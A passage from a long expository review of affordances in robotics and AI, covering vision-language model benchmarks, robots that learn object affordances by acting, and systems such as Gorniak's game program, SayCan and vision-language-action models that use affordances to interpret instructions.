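All these tests assume a roughly human way of handling objects. In *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026) described six non-humanoid robot bodies to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. One was a cylinder 0.3 metres wide and 0.5 metres tall that could scoop objects off the ground if they weighed less than 1 kilogram and were no wider than 0.3 metres. The models received frames from real and computer-generated videos, which showed 100 kinds of object in total, and listed what the robot could do with each object.

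Gemini did best with these robots, with an average F1 of 0.5. A model would get the same score if it found a third of the affordances and claimed no false ones. The models missed many things the robots could do but seldom claimed abilities the robots lacked.

The models did no better overall with a robot that had the abilities of a human. Claude scored 0.53, GPT-5 0.51 and Gemini 0.36. This was largely because only pushing, picking and lifting counted as correct answers. The models suggested throwing a tennis ball and squeezing a stuffed toy, which are real affordances but weren't on the list. For the other robots, a description of the body kept the models to the relevant actions.

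The clearest failure involved a robot that could lift things only by getting underneath them. Claude and GPT-5 often answered that it could lift objects lying on the floor. They were given the robot's description and could presumably detect the floor in the image, but they did not combine the two. Models also answered that a robot able to cut only paper, plastic and wood could cut golf balls and screwdrivers. This is less clearly a mistake, since both often contain plastic.

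A model with a body to control has to make such judgements continually. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a simulated human body and had them find an object in a house, walk up to it and, in about half of the episodes, sit on it. Every half second the model chose a movement, such as a step, a turn or sitting down, and a separate program took care of balance. The best model, Gemini 3.1, found the object in 65% of episodes and reached it in 42%, but sat on the object in only 17% of the episodes that required this.

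The models had little trouble recognising a sofa once it was in view, but they failed to keep track of their own bodies and to distinguish arriving from bumping into something. These are partly failures of memory and navigation, so they don't show that the models misjudge what a sofa affords. But sitting on a sofa also requires keeping track of one's body position. *Embodied4C* (2025), which tested ten models on cars, drones and robot arms, likewise identifies reasoning about space and time as the main bottleneck.

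### Will it fit?

Most of the models in these tests are no longer the strongest. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on 522 questions about photographs and videos, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. Models answered in their own words, and reviewers kept a question only if they all agreed on the answer. People got 93% right and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 54%.

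One group of questions concerned affordances and whether an action was feasible. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each got 56% of these right. The scores for this group are noisy, since Claude Opus 5.5 went from 54% to 41% and then to 56% as it was given more time to reason. Across the models, 62% of the failures in this group were errors about size or fit, and another 22% came from treating things that overlap in the picture as lined up in space. Only 7% came from misidentifying an object or person.

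This recalls Glenberg and Robertson's matchbook example. The VoxSim program could work out whether a spoon fits in a mug because someone had entered the measurements of both objects. Guo's models had to estimate measurements from a picture, and often got them wrong. In a set of trials, tools for zooming and cropping reduced errors about size and fit from 137 to 105. Errors about depth only went from 102 to 101, since enlarging a flat picture adds no information about depth.

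Even the strongest models still make elementary mistakes about what is in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The questions also came in groups of four similar ones, and a model passed a group only if it answered every question correctly on all four tries. A model that is right 98% of the time and makes its mistakes at random would pass only about 72% of the groups (0.98¹⁶).

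By this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 98% of the groups in mathematics and symbolic tasks and 90% of those in vision. The gap was wider for Gemini 4 Carbon (98% and 70%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (83% and 62%). Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions had pictures. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score fell by 42 percentage points in mathematics but only 3 in vision.

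Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so their test exaggerates how often models fail at everyday tasks. It also doesn't test affordances, but a robot that misjudges the position of a handle will reach for the wrong place even if it knows what handles are for.

### Which step fails

For common objects, identifying the action is the easiest part for models, which can do it from the word "button" alone. *Beyond APIs* (2026) reports a different result for a much wider range of objects, 2,678 physical tools. Thirteen models often chose a tool with a similar function instead of the right one, which the paper attributes to a lack of practical knowledge about what tools are for, not to poor visual perception. Both findings can be true, because text mentions buttons and doors often but says much less about the specialised tools of a trade.

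After recognising an object, models have trouble getting from the image the particular facts an action depends on, such as which part this is, how wide the gap is and whether one thing is behind another. Locating the part is included in this step, but GroundBench suggests that a location alone is not enough. The sofa and the 7% figure suggest that recognising the object is not the main problem either.

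The other weak step is fitting the action to a body, though the evidence for it is thinner and it is hard to separate from reading the picture. To judge whether a robot can get under a box, a model has to know the robot's height and see how far the box is off the floor. Stating these measurements in the prompt could separate the two steps. If the models then judged correctly what each robot could lift, their trouble would be with reading the picture. If they still said the robot could lift things off the floor, the trouble would be with fitting the action to the body.

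## Experiments in which agents learn affordances by acting

Vision-language models are often wrong when predicting from a picture whether an object will fit, open or lift. A robot can find out by trying. It pushes the object, records what happens, and after enough trials can predict the result of the next push. Nobody has to label images, and the robot learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones.

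An early experiment used Cog, a humanoid torso at MIT with flippers for hands. In *Learning About Objects Through Action*, Fitzpatrick, Metta and colleagues had Cog poke a juice bottle, a toy car, a cube and a ball about 100 times each, using four kinds of poke. Cog recorded the direction in which each object moved relative to the object's long axis. The car tended to roll along its long axis, and the bottle at right angles to its own. Cog then had to choose the poke most likely to make one of these objects roll. It made 15 mistakes in 100 trials, 12 of them because its arm moved imprecisely.

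Cog recognised the objects by their colours, so it had learned only how these four behaved. To predict whether a fifth object will roll, a robot has to learn what objects that roll have in common.

### An effect, an entity and a behaviour

Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues (2007), in *To afford or not to afford*, proposed a notation for what such a robot learns. An affordance relates an effect to an entity and a behaviour:

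(effect, (entity, behaviour))

The entity is what the robot senses before it acts, the behaviour is the movement it makes, and the effect is the change it senses afterwards. Suppose a robot pushes four things on a table:

- (rolled away, (red ball, push))
- (rolled away, (blue ball, push))
- (slid and stopped, (red box, push))
- (slid and stopped, (grey box, push))

Each line records one trial and predicts nothing. To get an affordance, the robot has to merge the trials that had the same effect and find what their entities share. The balls differ in colour, and one of the boxes is red too, so colour is no guide. But both balls are round and neither box is. The robot can now write

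(rolled away, (<anything round>, push))

and predict that a green ball will roll. The word "ball" is there only for the reader's benefit. The robot has sensor readings, and its class of round things is whatever pattern in those readings separates the trials that ended in rolling from the rest. Four trials can easily mislead it. If both balls were smaller than both boxes, it might conclude that small things roll, and if it had never pushed a box, that everything does.

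Behaviours that have the same effect can form a class in the same way. Lifting a can with the left hand has the same effect as lifting it with the right, so a robot with one hand full can use the other. Pairs of an environment feature and a behaviour can also form a class, since swimming a river and walking a road both get the traveller across. Şahin and colleagues put the effect first so that a robot can start from a goal and look up every way of achieving it.

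This grouping assumes that the robot can already tell when two effects are the same. A blue can going up looks different to a camera than a red can going up. Şahin and colleagues called this a chicken-and-egg problem, and in their experiments they decided in advance what counted as success.

In those experiments, a mobile robot had to learn where it could drive in a room full of boxes, cylinders and spheres. Spheres did not count as obstacles because the robot could roll them aside. Its range scanner supplied 39 measurements for each of 900 squares in its view, or 35,100 numbers. After 2,000 simulated trials, the robot predicted whether a movement would succeed with about 95% accuracy in new layouts, and only about 1% of the numbers mattered. In another experiment, it trained only on cylinders lying on their sides, which roll out of the way only in some orientations. It then correctly classified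 all the boxes and upright cylinders as obstacles and 83% of the spheres as passable, although it had trained on none of these.

The notation has no separate term for the agent's body, which was central to Gibson's account, but the behaviour term reflects it because the result of a push depends on what does the pushing. When Şahin and colleagues placed two boxes in front of the trained robot, it predicted that it could pass between them only if the gap was wide enough for its own frame. Nothing in the program represented the width of the gap or of the robot, so a wider robot would have to collect its own trials. People also judge openings relative to their own bodies, as Warren and Whang found in 1987 when they compared gap width with shoulder width.

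### Attaching words to effects

A robot that can predict effects still has no words for them. In Salvi, Montesano and colleagues (2011), *Language Bootstrapping*, people supplied the words. The robot, a torso called Baltazar, had already learned how grasping, tapping and touching affect objects of various shapes, sizes and colours. People then described aloud what it was doing, and the program estimated how often each word went with each action, feature and effect. To carry out a request, the robot picks the action a and object o that make the words most probable. If it has no prior preference, it maximises

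p(w₁ | a, o) × p(w₂ | a, o) × …

Suppose people say "moving" in 80% of descriptions of tapping a ball but in 10% of descriptions of touching one, and say "ball" in 90% of both. For the words "moving" and "ball", tapping scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and touching scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the robot taps the ball. The program ignores word order, as LSA did. This does little harm while the robot handles one object at a time, but the program would treat "put the cup on the box" and "put the box on the cup" as the same command.

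In *Verb Concepts from Affordances*, Kalkan, Dağ and colleagues argued that a verb such as "lift" should be tied to an effect rather than a particular movement, because a robot can lift a box in several ways and any one of them may fail. Their robot, the child-sized humanoid iCub, tried six behaviours on 35 objects. A person labelled the results of 413 trials with terms such as "moved left", "grasped" and "knocked". For each label, the program built a rough definition from how every measured feature changed: up (+), down (−), not at all (0) or unpredictably (*). It ignores the features that change unpredictably. For example, the object's height goes down for "knocked", and its sideways position goes up for "moved right".

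The same push to the left made cubes move left and made balls "disappear", because they rolled out of the camera's view. The robot could predict these effects for each behaviour with an average accuracy of at least 90%. When given a verb, it looked for any behaviour that should produce the right effect on the object in front of it. Kalkan and colleagues connect this to the Indexical Hypothesis, and it resembles how a reader is supposed to combine "stood on" with the affordances of a particular chair.

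However, the program compares only the start of each trial with the end, so it does not record how the object moved. A ball that rolls half a metre and a box that slides half a metre have moved equally far, but English has different verbs for the two movements.

### Rolling and sliding

Merullo, Ebert and colleagues (2022), in *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations*, trained a neural network on objects' whole movements. They put 39 objects, one at a time, in an empty room in the game engine Unity and gave each a random push or throw. The network received the object's position 60 times a second, as the centre and eight corners of an imaginary box around it. It learned to predict the next 8 to 16 positions by minimising the squared error of its predictions, and received no words or labels.

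The motion of these nine points distinguishes rolling from sliding. For example, a ball with a radius of 10 centimetres fits in an imaginary box that turns with it. As the ball rolls, its centre stays 10 centimetres above the floor. A corner of the box is √2 × 10, or about 14, centimetres from the axis of rotation, so it moves between 24 centimetres above the floor and 4 below it. When an object slides, each corner of its box stays at a constant height.

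Merullo and colleagues then froze the network and trained simple classifiers on its internal representations. The classifiers predicted whether objects held out of training could roll, slide, bounce, be stacked, contain things, or be grasped by wrapping a hand around them. Guessing would be right half the time. The network outscored one trained on videos of such events by 4 to 11 percentage points on all six affordances. It did so even for stacking and containing, which never happened in the simulation. This is presumably because an object's shape also affects how it tumbles.

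The comparison makes training look more useful than it was, though. An untrained copy of the network, with random weights, also beat the video network on all six affordances. Much of the advantage must therefore come from the exact three-dimensional coordinates, which a real robot would have to work out from its cameras. Training often, but not always, improved the scores further. Adding pictures of the object helped with three affordances and hurt with the other three.

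The evidence about verbs is more encouraging. In a version that received positions but no pictures, rolling and sliding objects formed separate clusters, which did not appear in the untrained copy. Removing only the spin from a rolling object changed the classifier's output more than changing its mass or speed did, as it should, because rolling involves spin. The output also shifted away from "roll" when the object soon stopped, which is irrelevant to whether it rolled, but this seldom changed the final classification.

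No agent in this simulation has a body. This hardly matters for "roll", because whether a thing rolls when pushed depends little on who pushes it. It matters more for grasping, because the labels assume a human hand, which the network never encountered.

### A ring that looks like a ball

Kilic, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction*, also had a network predict whole movements, but gave it a robot arm, again in simulation. The arm made 5,000 random pushes and pick-and-place movements with a ball, a cube and a long block in three orientations. The network had to predict where the object would go and what the arm would sense. It could pass on only three binary digits about the object and five about the action, enough for 8 classes of objects and 32 of actions. With so few codes, the best strategy is to give the same code to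 things that behave alike.

Kilic and colleagues then gave the robot five new objects, including a ring. The network classed the ring with the ball based on its depth image, but a ring lying on a table does not roll when pushed. So they had the robot interact with each new object three times, compare the results with its predictions for each known class, and choose the class with the smallest error. Suppose a pushed ring moves 20 centimetres, and the robot predicts 60 for a ball and 21 for a cube. The errors are 40 and 1, so the robot classes the ring with the cube.

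When stacking the ring or a T-shaped block on another object, the robot succeeded significantly more often with the class it had found by trying than with the one suggested by the image. It was still far from reliable, with success rates between 31% and 56% across the five new objects. People had programmed the basic pushing and grasping movements, so the robot only discovered useful variations on them.

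### A million pulls

Drawers and doors are harder to learn about than balls because most of their surface does not respond to a pull. *Where2Act* (Mo, Guibas and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on simulated contact with 972 pieces of furniture and household objects with moving parts, covering 15 kinds of object. A gripper touched a point on an object, then pushed or pulled, and the attempt counted as a success if the part moved far enough in roughly the intended direction. From an image or a depth scan, a network learned to score how likely each visible point was to respond, suggest gripper angles, and estimate each angle's chance of success.

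Only about 1% of random pulls worked. Mo and colleagues wanted about 10,000 initial successes for each action, which for pulling meant about a million attempts. At ten seconds per attempt, that would take a real robot almost four months of continuous running. To waste fewer attempts, they later made half of them at points where the network predicted success. They kept the other half random to find places where the network wrongly predicted failure.

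These are the percentages of attempts that succeeded in the simulator, with depth scans as input:

| | New objects of familiar kinds: random | Trained | Unfamiliar kinds: random | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 6.8 | 28.5 | 3.8 | 14.7 |
| Pulling | 1.1 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 7.9 |

The trained networks did four to seven times as well as chance, even with kinds of objects they had not been trained on, such as safes and washing machines. But more than nine pulls in ten failed. The gripper also floated freely, so a robot arm might not be able to reach every point that the gripper could pull. Mo and colleagues showed that the predictions looked sensible on real scans and photographs, but did not try them on a real robot.

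Some successors of Where2Act touch an object first to find out how its parts move. *KinScene* (2024), a paper on mobile robots, cites AdaAfford, which adapts its predictions to an object after a few trial contacts, and another such successor designed for partly hidden objects.

### Watching people

Robots can also learn from videos of people, which takes less trial and error. In a film of someone opening a drawer, for example, the person has already found the handle. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes a system called VRB that learns from such videos where people touch things and how their hands move afterwards. A robot can then use VRB's predictions to decide where to explore. *VLAff* (2026) presents a system that jointly learns where to touch, how to grasp and what path to follow.

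Human video, like photographs, contains few failures, a weakness that Mo and colleagues had already pointed out. People also have different bodies from robots. The survey warns that a robot may identify the right part of an object and still be unable to make the predicted movement.

Recent systems have narrowed this gap. *BridgeACT* (2026) learns where to grasp and how to move from videos of people, without robot demonstrations. A separate grasping program and controller turn its predictions into a real robot's movements. *EgoLoAF* (2026) trained a humanoid robot on first-person recordings of people doing four tasks, such as putting a tissue in a bin. The robot's average score rose from 53.2 to 73.1 when it also received information about the current relation between its hand and the object. A robot trained by remote control, which is more laborious, scored 74.4 without this information.

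In *AffordanceWAM* (2026), adding videos of people improved the robot's control if the model learned from them where the important contact takes place, but worsened it otherwise.

In these systems, "affordance" has come to mean a contact region and a path for the hand. This definition is useful for opening a drawer, but it covers only a small part of what Gibson meant and leaves out the reasons someone might want to open the drawer.

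### Being told

No amount of pushing and pulling would teach a robot that it is polite to pass a knife handle first, or what Gibson's postbox is for. Sarathy, Oosterveld and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Cognitive Affordances for Objects from Natural Language Instruction*, built a system that people can simply tell. From the sentence "To pass a knife grab the knife by the blade", it derives a rule:

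knife and passing ⇒ grasp the blade, with confidence between 0.95 and 1

The confidence can reflect how much the robot trusts the speaker, or words such as "often" and "occasionally". Under another rule, the robot picks up a knife by its handle when nobody is waiting for it. When someone asks for "something used for cutting", the robot finds the knife, looks up the rule for passing, and considers only grips on the blade.

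In a simulation without sensor noise, the robot learned 32 rules and responded correctly to every command in ten scenes. Sarathy and colleagues had expected this, because in that setting only a fault in the program could cause a mistake. They also demonstrated the system on a real robot. When they reversed the rankings so that a shoe was the best container and a mug the worst, the robot chose the shoe. It had no experience of liquids or leaks that could have contradicted what it had been told.

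### What each route leaves out

| Route | Main cost | Failures | New objects | New bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials by a real robot | time, wear and breakages | plentiful | if they resemble familiar ones in ways that matter | new trials |
| Simulated contact | computing, and building the objects | plentiful | some success with unfamiliar kinds | new simulations |
| Human video | little for collection, more for processing | rare | wide variety on film | conversion from hands to grippers |
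| Instruction | one sentence per rule | only those that someone mentions | whatever the words cover | the rule may carry over, but not the grip |

In simulation, trials are easy to run and failures are plentiful, but the failures are only as realistic as the simulated physics. A simulated drawer, for example, sticks only if somebody has programmed it to. Şahin and colleagues checked their driving robot in the real world, but driving around boxes depends on few physical details. Grasping is harder to simulate well because it depends on friction and on how much objects give when squeezed.

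Video, trials and instructions each supply information that the others lack. Video can suggest where to touch a drawer, which would avoid most of the million random pulls, and the robot can then learn from a few trials what it can do with that particular drawer. An instruction adds customs that neither video nor trials would reveal. A robot that keeps the success estimates from its trials can also use them to choose its next step when given a task.

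### Better meanings or only better control?

For control, the benefit is clear. Robots that had learned from effects stacked more objects and chose better places to push.

The case that acting gives agents better word meanings is weaker. Roy required a grounded belief to predict the results of acting, and Kalkan's iCub comes closer to this than a model that has only read about objects. The robot can predict that a particular object will be "moved left" when its arm pushes it, and it applies the term to any movement that has this effect. But iCub had only eight such labels, and some of them reflect its equipment more than the world. For example, it used "disappeared" for a ball that left the table, which a person who saw this happen would be unlikely to say.

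None of these experiments tested whether acting improves a robot's understanding of sentences. Kalkan and Salvi attached words to what their robots had learned but did not compare the results with meanings learned from text. Merullo used classifiers to distinguish "roll" from "slide" in a network that had not been trained on either word. Language models that have never handled objects can also infer that a swimming cap can be used to carry water.

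It is also unclear how much the acting itself contributes. In Merullo's experiment, a program did the pushing and the network learned from the recordings. Kilic's network likewise learned from a store of random trials, and another network could have learned the same things from the same store. If so, learning depends on a record of what was tried and what happened, including the many failures that people neither film nor write down. A robot is a good way to produce such a record, but a different system can learn from it.

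## Systems that use affordances to interpret instructions

A robot that knows what it can do with the things around it still has to work out which of those actions a speaker wants, and the speaker's words often don't specify which. "Let's do that again" names no object and hardly any action, but someone who has been working with the speaker usually knows what to do. Peter Gorniak, a doctoral student of Deb Roy's at MIT, thought that listeners keep track of what they and the speaker could do next and use the words to choose among these possibilities. He built a program that worked this way, and robot builders have since combined language with affordances on a much larger scale.

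### Doors as things to do

Gorniak (2005), in *The Affordance-Based Concept*, proposed that a person's concept of a door is the set of interactions the person expects to be able to have with doors. He called these perceived affordances because the person may be wrong about them, for example by expecting to be able to sit on a chair that turns out to be made of paper. In Glenberg and Robertson's account, a reader first links "the door" to a particular door and then derives its affordances, whereas in Gorniak's account a listener goes directly from the word to a set of possible actions.

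Gorniak tested the idea in *Neverwinter Nights*, a computer role-playing game, with a puzzle that took two players to solve. For example, one player had to pull a lever to open a door while the other went through it to fetch a key from a chest. One player typed instructions, and the other could reply only with a few simple signals. His program followed the game, read each instruction and predicted what the listener would do next.

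The program recognises plans with a grammar, much as other programs analyse sentences. One of its rules, slightly simplified, is

fetch the key → get from room 1 to room 2, open the chest, take the key

Further rules break down each step. Getting to room 2 requires a door the player can pass through, which the other player can provide by pulling a lever, unlocking the door or breaking it down. Each rule has a probability, and the program ranks the plans that fit what has happened so far by multiplying the probabilities of the rules in each plan. It uses partly completed rules to predict what may come next. If a player has just entered room 2, the program predicts that the player will unlock the chest or break it open. Gorniak counts each of these predictions as a perceived affordance.

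Words then filter the predictions. Gorniak and Roy (2007) summed up the method in the title of a journal article, *Situated Language Understanding as Filtering Perceived Affordances*. Suppose the program has predicted six interactions for a listener who reads "open the door on the left":

| Predicted interaction | Passes "door" | Passes "on the left" | Passes "open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| open the left-hand door | yes | yes | yes |
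| break down the left-hand door | yes | yes | no |
| walk through the left-hand door | yes | yes | no |
| open the right-hand door | yes | no | |
| pull the left-hand lever | no | | |
| unlock the chest | no | | |

"Door" narrows the possible interactions to four, "on the left" narrows them to three, and "open" narrows them to one, which the program predicts. If the listener can't perform that interaction from the current room, the program plans a route and predicts the first step. One player typed "can you go to the other lever again please?" The program interpreted "the other lever" as lever-pulling that had been available to the listener earlier but was not available now, so it predicted that the listener would walk into the next room.

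"Let's do that again" mentions no door or lever that the program could use to filter its predictions, so it searches for past predictions that the players acted on. It interprets the phrase as a request to repeat the last thing they did together. If one player has just pulled a lever so that the other could go through a door, the program predicts that they will do this again. "Now!" doesn't rule out any predictions, so the program chooses the one that was already most probable. An earlier program by Gorniak and Roy filtered objects instead of interactions. It could interpret "the green one on the left", but it could not represent "now" or "do that again".

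In *Speech, Space and Purpose*, Gorniak, Orkin and Roy report that the newer program predicted the listener's action correctly 70% of the time, compared with 14% for random choice.

### How much the words added

Random choice is a low bar, because a program that understood the puzzle and ignored the instructions would also beat it. Gorniak's thesis includes this comparison. These are the percentages of correct predictions for instructions that the listener followed:

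| Instructions | With the words | Ignoring the words |
|---|---|---|
| All, in the games used to build the program | 72 | 66 |
| All, in new games | 70 | 64 |
| Longer than one word, in the games used to build it | 61 | 50 |
| Longer than one word, in new games | 68 | 60 |

The new games contained 64 such instructions, so the words made a difference to about four predictions. Half of the instructions were single words such as "now" and "go", which could hardly have helped. The words helped more in the longer instructions.

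Gorniak took the high scores without words as support for his theory, since they show how much of an instruction's meaning comes from the situation. That is a fair conclusion about people, because a player who types "now" relies on the listener to know the rest. But the scores also show that a program can seem to understand instructions when it is mostly predicting what any sensible player would do next.

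The program's worst limitation is that it has an exact model of how the puzzle works, while the players do not. Some players suspected that pulling two levers at the same moment would have a special effect. If they then typed "let's try that again", they meant pulling both levers together, but the program had no plan for that to repeat. Descriptions are a problem for the same reason. "There's a locked door in this room" should change what the listener expects to be able to do, as the sentence about the 20-kilogram bag did in the example by Tamari and colleagues, but the door was already in the model Gorniak's program used.

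The plan grammar also had thousands of rules for one puzzle, many of which covered only a single arrangement of players in rooms. Like the action networks of simulation grammars and the entries in VoxML, it would be hard to extend to an ordinary kitchen.

### Useful times possible

Seventeen years later, a team at Google put such a system in a kitchen, using trained networks in place of the plan grammar and the word filters. The system, SayCan, controlled a mobile robot with one arm (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*).

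A language model that receives the message "I spilled my drink, can you help?" may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that doesn't have one. SayCan avoids this by giving the language model a fixed list of the robot's skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". The model, Google's PaLM, scores how probable each description is as the next step in a reply to the user. A second network uses the camera image to estimate how likely each skill is to succeed from where the robot is. SayCan multiplies the two numbers:

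score = p(useful next step | instruction) × p(success | current situation)

The robot performs the skill with the highest score. SayCan then adds that skill to the reply and scores the list again, repeating this until "done" has the highest score.

The success estimates came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. If picking up a can from a certain position works eight times out of ten, the average reward is 0.8, so a network that learns to predict the average reward also learns the probability of success. Ahn and colleagues call this probability the skill's affordance. It fits Gibson's definition quite well, because it depends on the robot's arm and position as well as the can.

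The project's web page, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), has an example in which the two numbers disagree. The language model prefers "pick up the sponge", but the robot can't pick up a sponge that it hasn't found yet. With invented figures, the choice after someone spills a cola might look like this:

| Skill | Useful | Will succeed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
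| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| pick up the cola can | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| go to the table | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

The robot looks for a sponge. Once a sponge is in front of it, its chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85. The reply already includes "find a sponge", so repeating that step would be a poor continuation, and the robot chooses "pick up the sponge" instead.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a copy of an office kitchen. At least two of three raters judged its series of skills correct for 84% of them. When SayCan chose skills by the language model's score alone, without the success estimate, the figure was 67%. The gap was widest for 11 instructions in which the right plan depended on the current state, such as "Put the coke on the counter" when the robot might already be holding it. SayCan planned seven of these correctly (64%), and the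 language model alone planned two (18%).

A third version let the language model write a plan freely and then matched each step to the most similar skill. It planned correctly for 74% of the instructions, more than the version that used only the language model's score. For the 15 instructions in plain, explicit wording, it was right every time and SayCan was right 14 times. The success estimate therefore seems to matter most when the situation changes what the robot should do, which is where one would expect affordances to matter.

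The robot was better at planning than at carrying out its plans. It completed 74% of the instructions in the copy of the kitchen and 60% in the real one. The language model caused about two-thirds of the errors, often by stopping after the first of two objects. It also had trouble with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", though it improved when it wrote a short explanation of the request before choosing.

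SayCan gives affordances a smaller part in understanding than Gorniak did. In his program, the predicted interactions are the meanings of the words. In SayCan, the language model interprets the request without visual input from the kitchen, and the success estimates then rule out steps that would fail. This is closer to the order that Mahon and Caramazza proposed for people, in which understanding comes first and the motor system becomes active afterwards. SayCan's results therefore show that affordances help a robot act sensibly on an instruction, but they are no evidence for the stronger claim that a sentence gets its meaning from affordances.

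### Affordances as limits on search

SayCan estimates whether the next skill will succeed, but not what the world will look like afterwards. A system that plans several steps ahead has to predict the result of every action it considers, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with each added step. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, use affordances to decide which actions' results are worth predicting.

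They define an affordance through an intent, which is what the agent means to happen when it performs an action. Let s be the current state, o an action and τ a course of events. P_I(τ | s, o) is the probability of that course of events according to the intent, and P_true(τ | s, o) is its real probability. The action is an affordance in state s if

d(P_I, P_true) ≤ ζ

where d is some measure of the difference between the two sets of probabilities and ζ is how much difference the designer will tolerate.

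For example, the intent of "pick up the block" is that the block ends up in the gripper. Suppose this happens 95% of the time when the gripper is next to the block. If d is the gap between the intended and actual success rates, it is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and the action is an affordance for any tolerance of 0.05 or more. The gripper always misses from across the room, so d is 1 and the action is not an affordance. Şahin and colleagues also defined affordances by their effects, but their notation did not specify how reliable an effect has to be.

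Searching only the affordances can greatly reduce the number of attempts. Suppose a robot has 20 actions, only four are affordances in any state, and only one sequence of five actions completes the task. Random search takes 20⁵ = 3.2 million attempts on average through all the actions, but 4⁵ = 1,024 through the affordances.

But if the list of affordances leaves out an action that the task needs, the search will never succeed. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore let the search occasionally try an unlisted action. They proved that a method that adjusts how often this happens needs at most e(2L + 3) times as many attempts as the best fixed frequency, where L is the number of steps. For five steps the factor is about 35, so the search in the example would take at most about 36,000 attempts, still far fewer than 3.2 million.

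The idea was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. A language model predicted the result of each action, and in one version it first listed the possible actions. With three blocks and a limit of four simulated searches, the version without a list never found a solution. The version with a list needed 2.75 searches on average and finished the task in five steps. It also scored higher with five and seven blocks. Each average comes from only four runs.

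The list did not reduce the number of calls to the language model (43 with the list, 40 without), because making the list also takes calls. When an ordinary program supplied a correct list, the calls fell to 16 and the robot finished in two steps, so the language model's own list evidently had mistakes.

Language played little part in this experiment. The instruction was always the same, and the simulator scored each state, so the robot never had to interpret the instruction. The affordances made planning more efficient but did not help with interpretation.

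### When the scene gives the task away

Vision-language-action models turn images and an instruction into robot movements. They learn mostly from demonstrations in which a person steers the robot through a task. They have no list of skills or separate estimates of success, and anything they learn about affordances is spread across the network's weights.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, point out a flaw in how people usually collect these demonstrations. An operator sets up a scene and repeats one task in it many times. If every picture of a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", a model can learn to open cabinets and disregard the words. Lian and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule, where v is what the camera sees, ℓ the instruction and a the action:

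π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

The left side is the probability of the action given both the scene and the instruction. On the right, p(a | v) is its probability given the scene alone, and the fraction is the factor by which the instruction changes that probability. Suppose a scene has a bowl, a stove and a drawer, and half of the demonstrations put the bowl on the stove and half put it in the drawer. For "put the bowl on the stove", p(ℓ | v) is 0.5. The fraction is 1 / 0.5 = 2 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, so the instruction determines the action. If all the demonstrations in that scene use the stove, the fraction is 1 / 1 = 1, and the model can learn nothing from the words that it could not learn from the picture.

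To find out how often this happens, Lian and colleagues trained models with the instructions hidden and compared them with models trained normally. These are the percentages of successful attempts in simulation, on a set of tasks called RoboCasa and the four parts of another called LIBERO:

| Tasks | Instructions hidden | Instructions given |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
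| LIBERO Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

In the first three parts of LIBERO, each scene has one task. In LIBERO Goal, several tasks share the same arrangement of objects, and the model without instructions nearly always fails.

Gorniak made the same check when he had his program ignore the words, but this result is more extreme. Most of these tests hardly measure whether a robot understands instructions. But they don't show that normally trained models ignore the words, since a model that ignored them could not have reached 97.4% on LIBERO Goal.

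Lian and colleagues' remedy is a training method that favours actions that make the instruction easier to infer than it is from the scene alone. On simulated scenes that looked quite different from the training data, the success rate rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. A real robot arm picking up and placing vegetables succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts, compared with 71 for the same model without the new method. They also recommend collecting more demonstrations in which one scene allows several tasks, which would address the cause of the problem.

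### The same bowl, a different destination

A model may learn to choose between two tasks it has practised without learning what each word contributes. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) tested this by keeping LIBERO's scenes and changing the instructions. For example, an instruction to put a bowl on a plate might become one to put it on the stove. They checked in the simulator that the objects were graspable and the destinations within reach. π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, attempted each task 20 times.

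| Instruction | Tasks | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 93.8 |
| Different object to move | 38 | 29.3 |
| Different drawer action | 3 | 31.7 |
| Different description of which object | 5 | 11.0 |
| Different destination | 13 | 0.0 |

The model failed all 260 attempts with a new destination. Some used LIBERO Goal scenes, where Lian's model had done well by using the words. The model probably treats "put the bowl on the stove" as a label for one practised movement, so it can use the label to select that movement but can't combine "the stove" with a different object. Bergen and Chang's grammar builds the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts, so a grammar of this kind should do better with new combinations.

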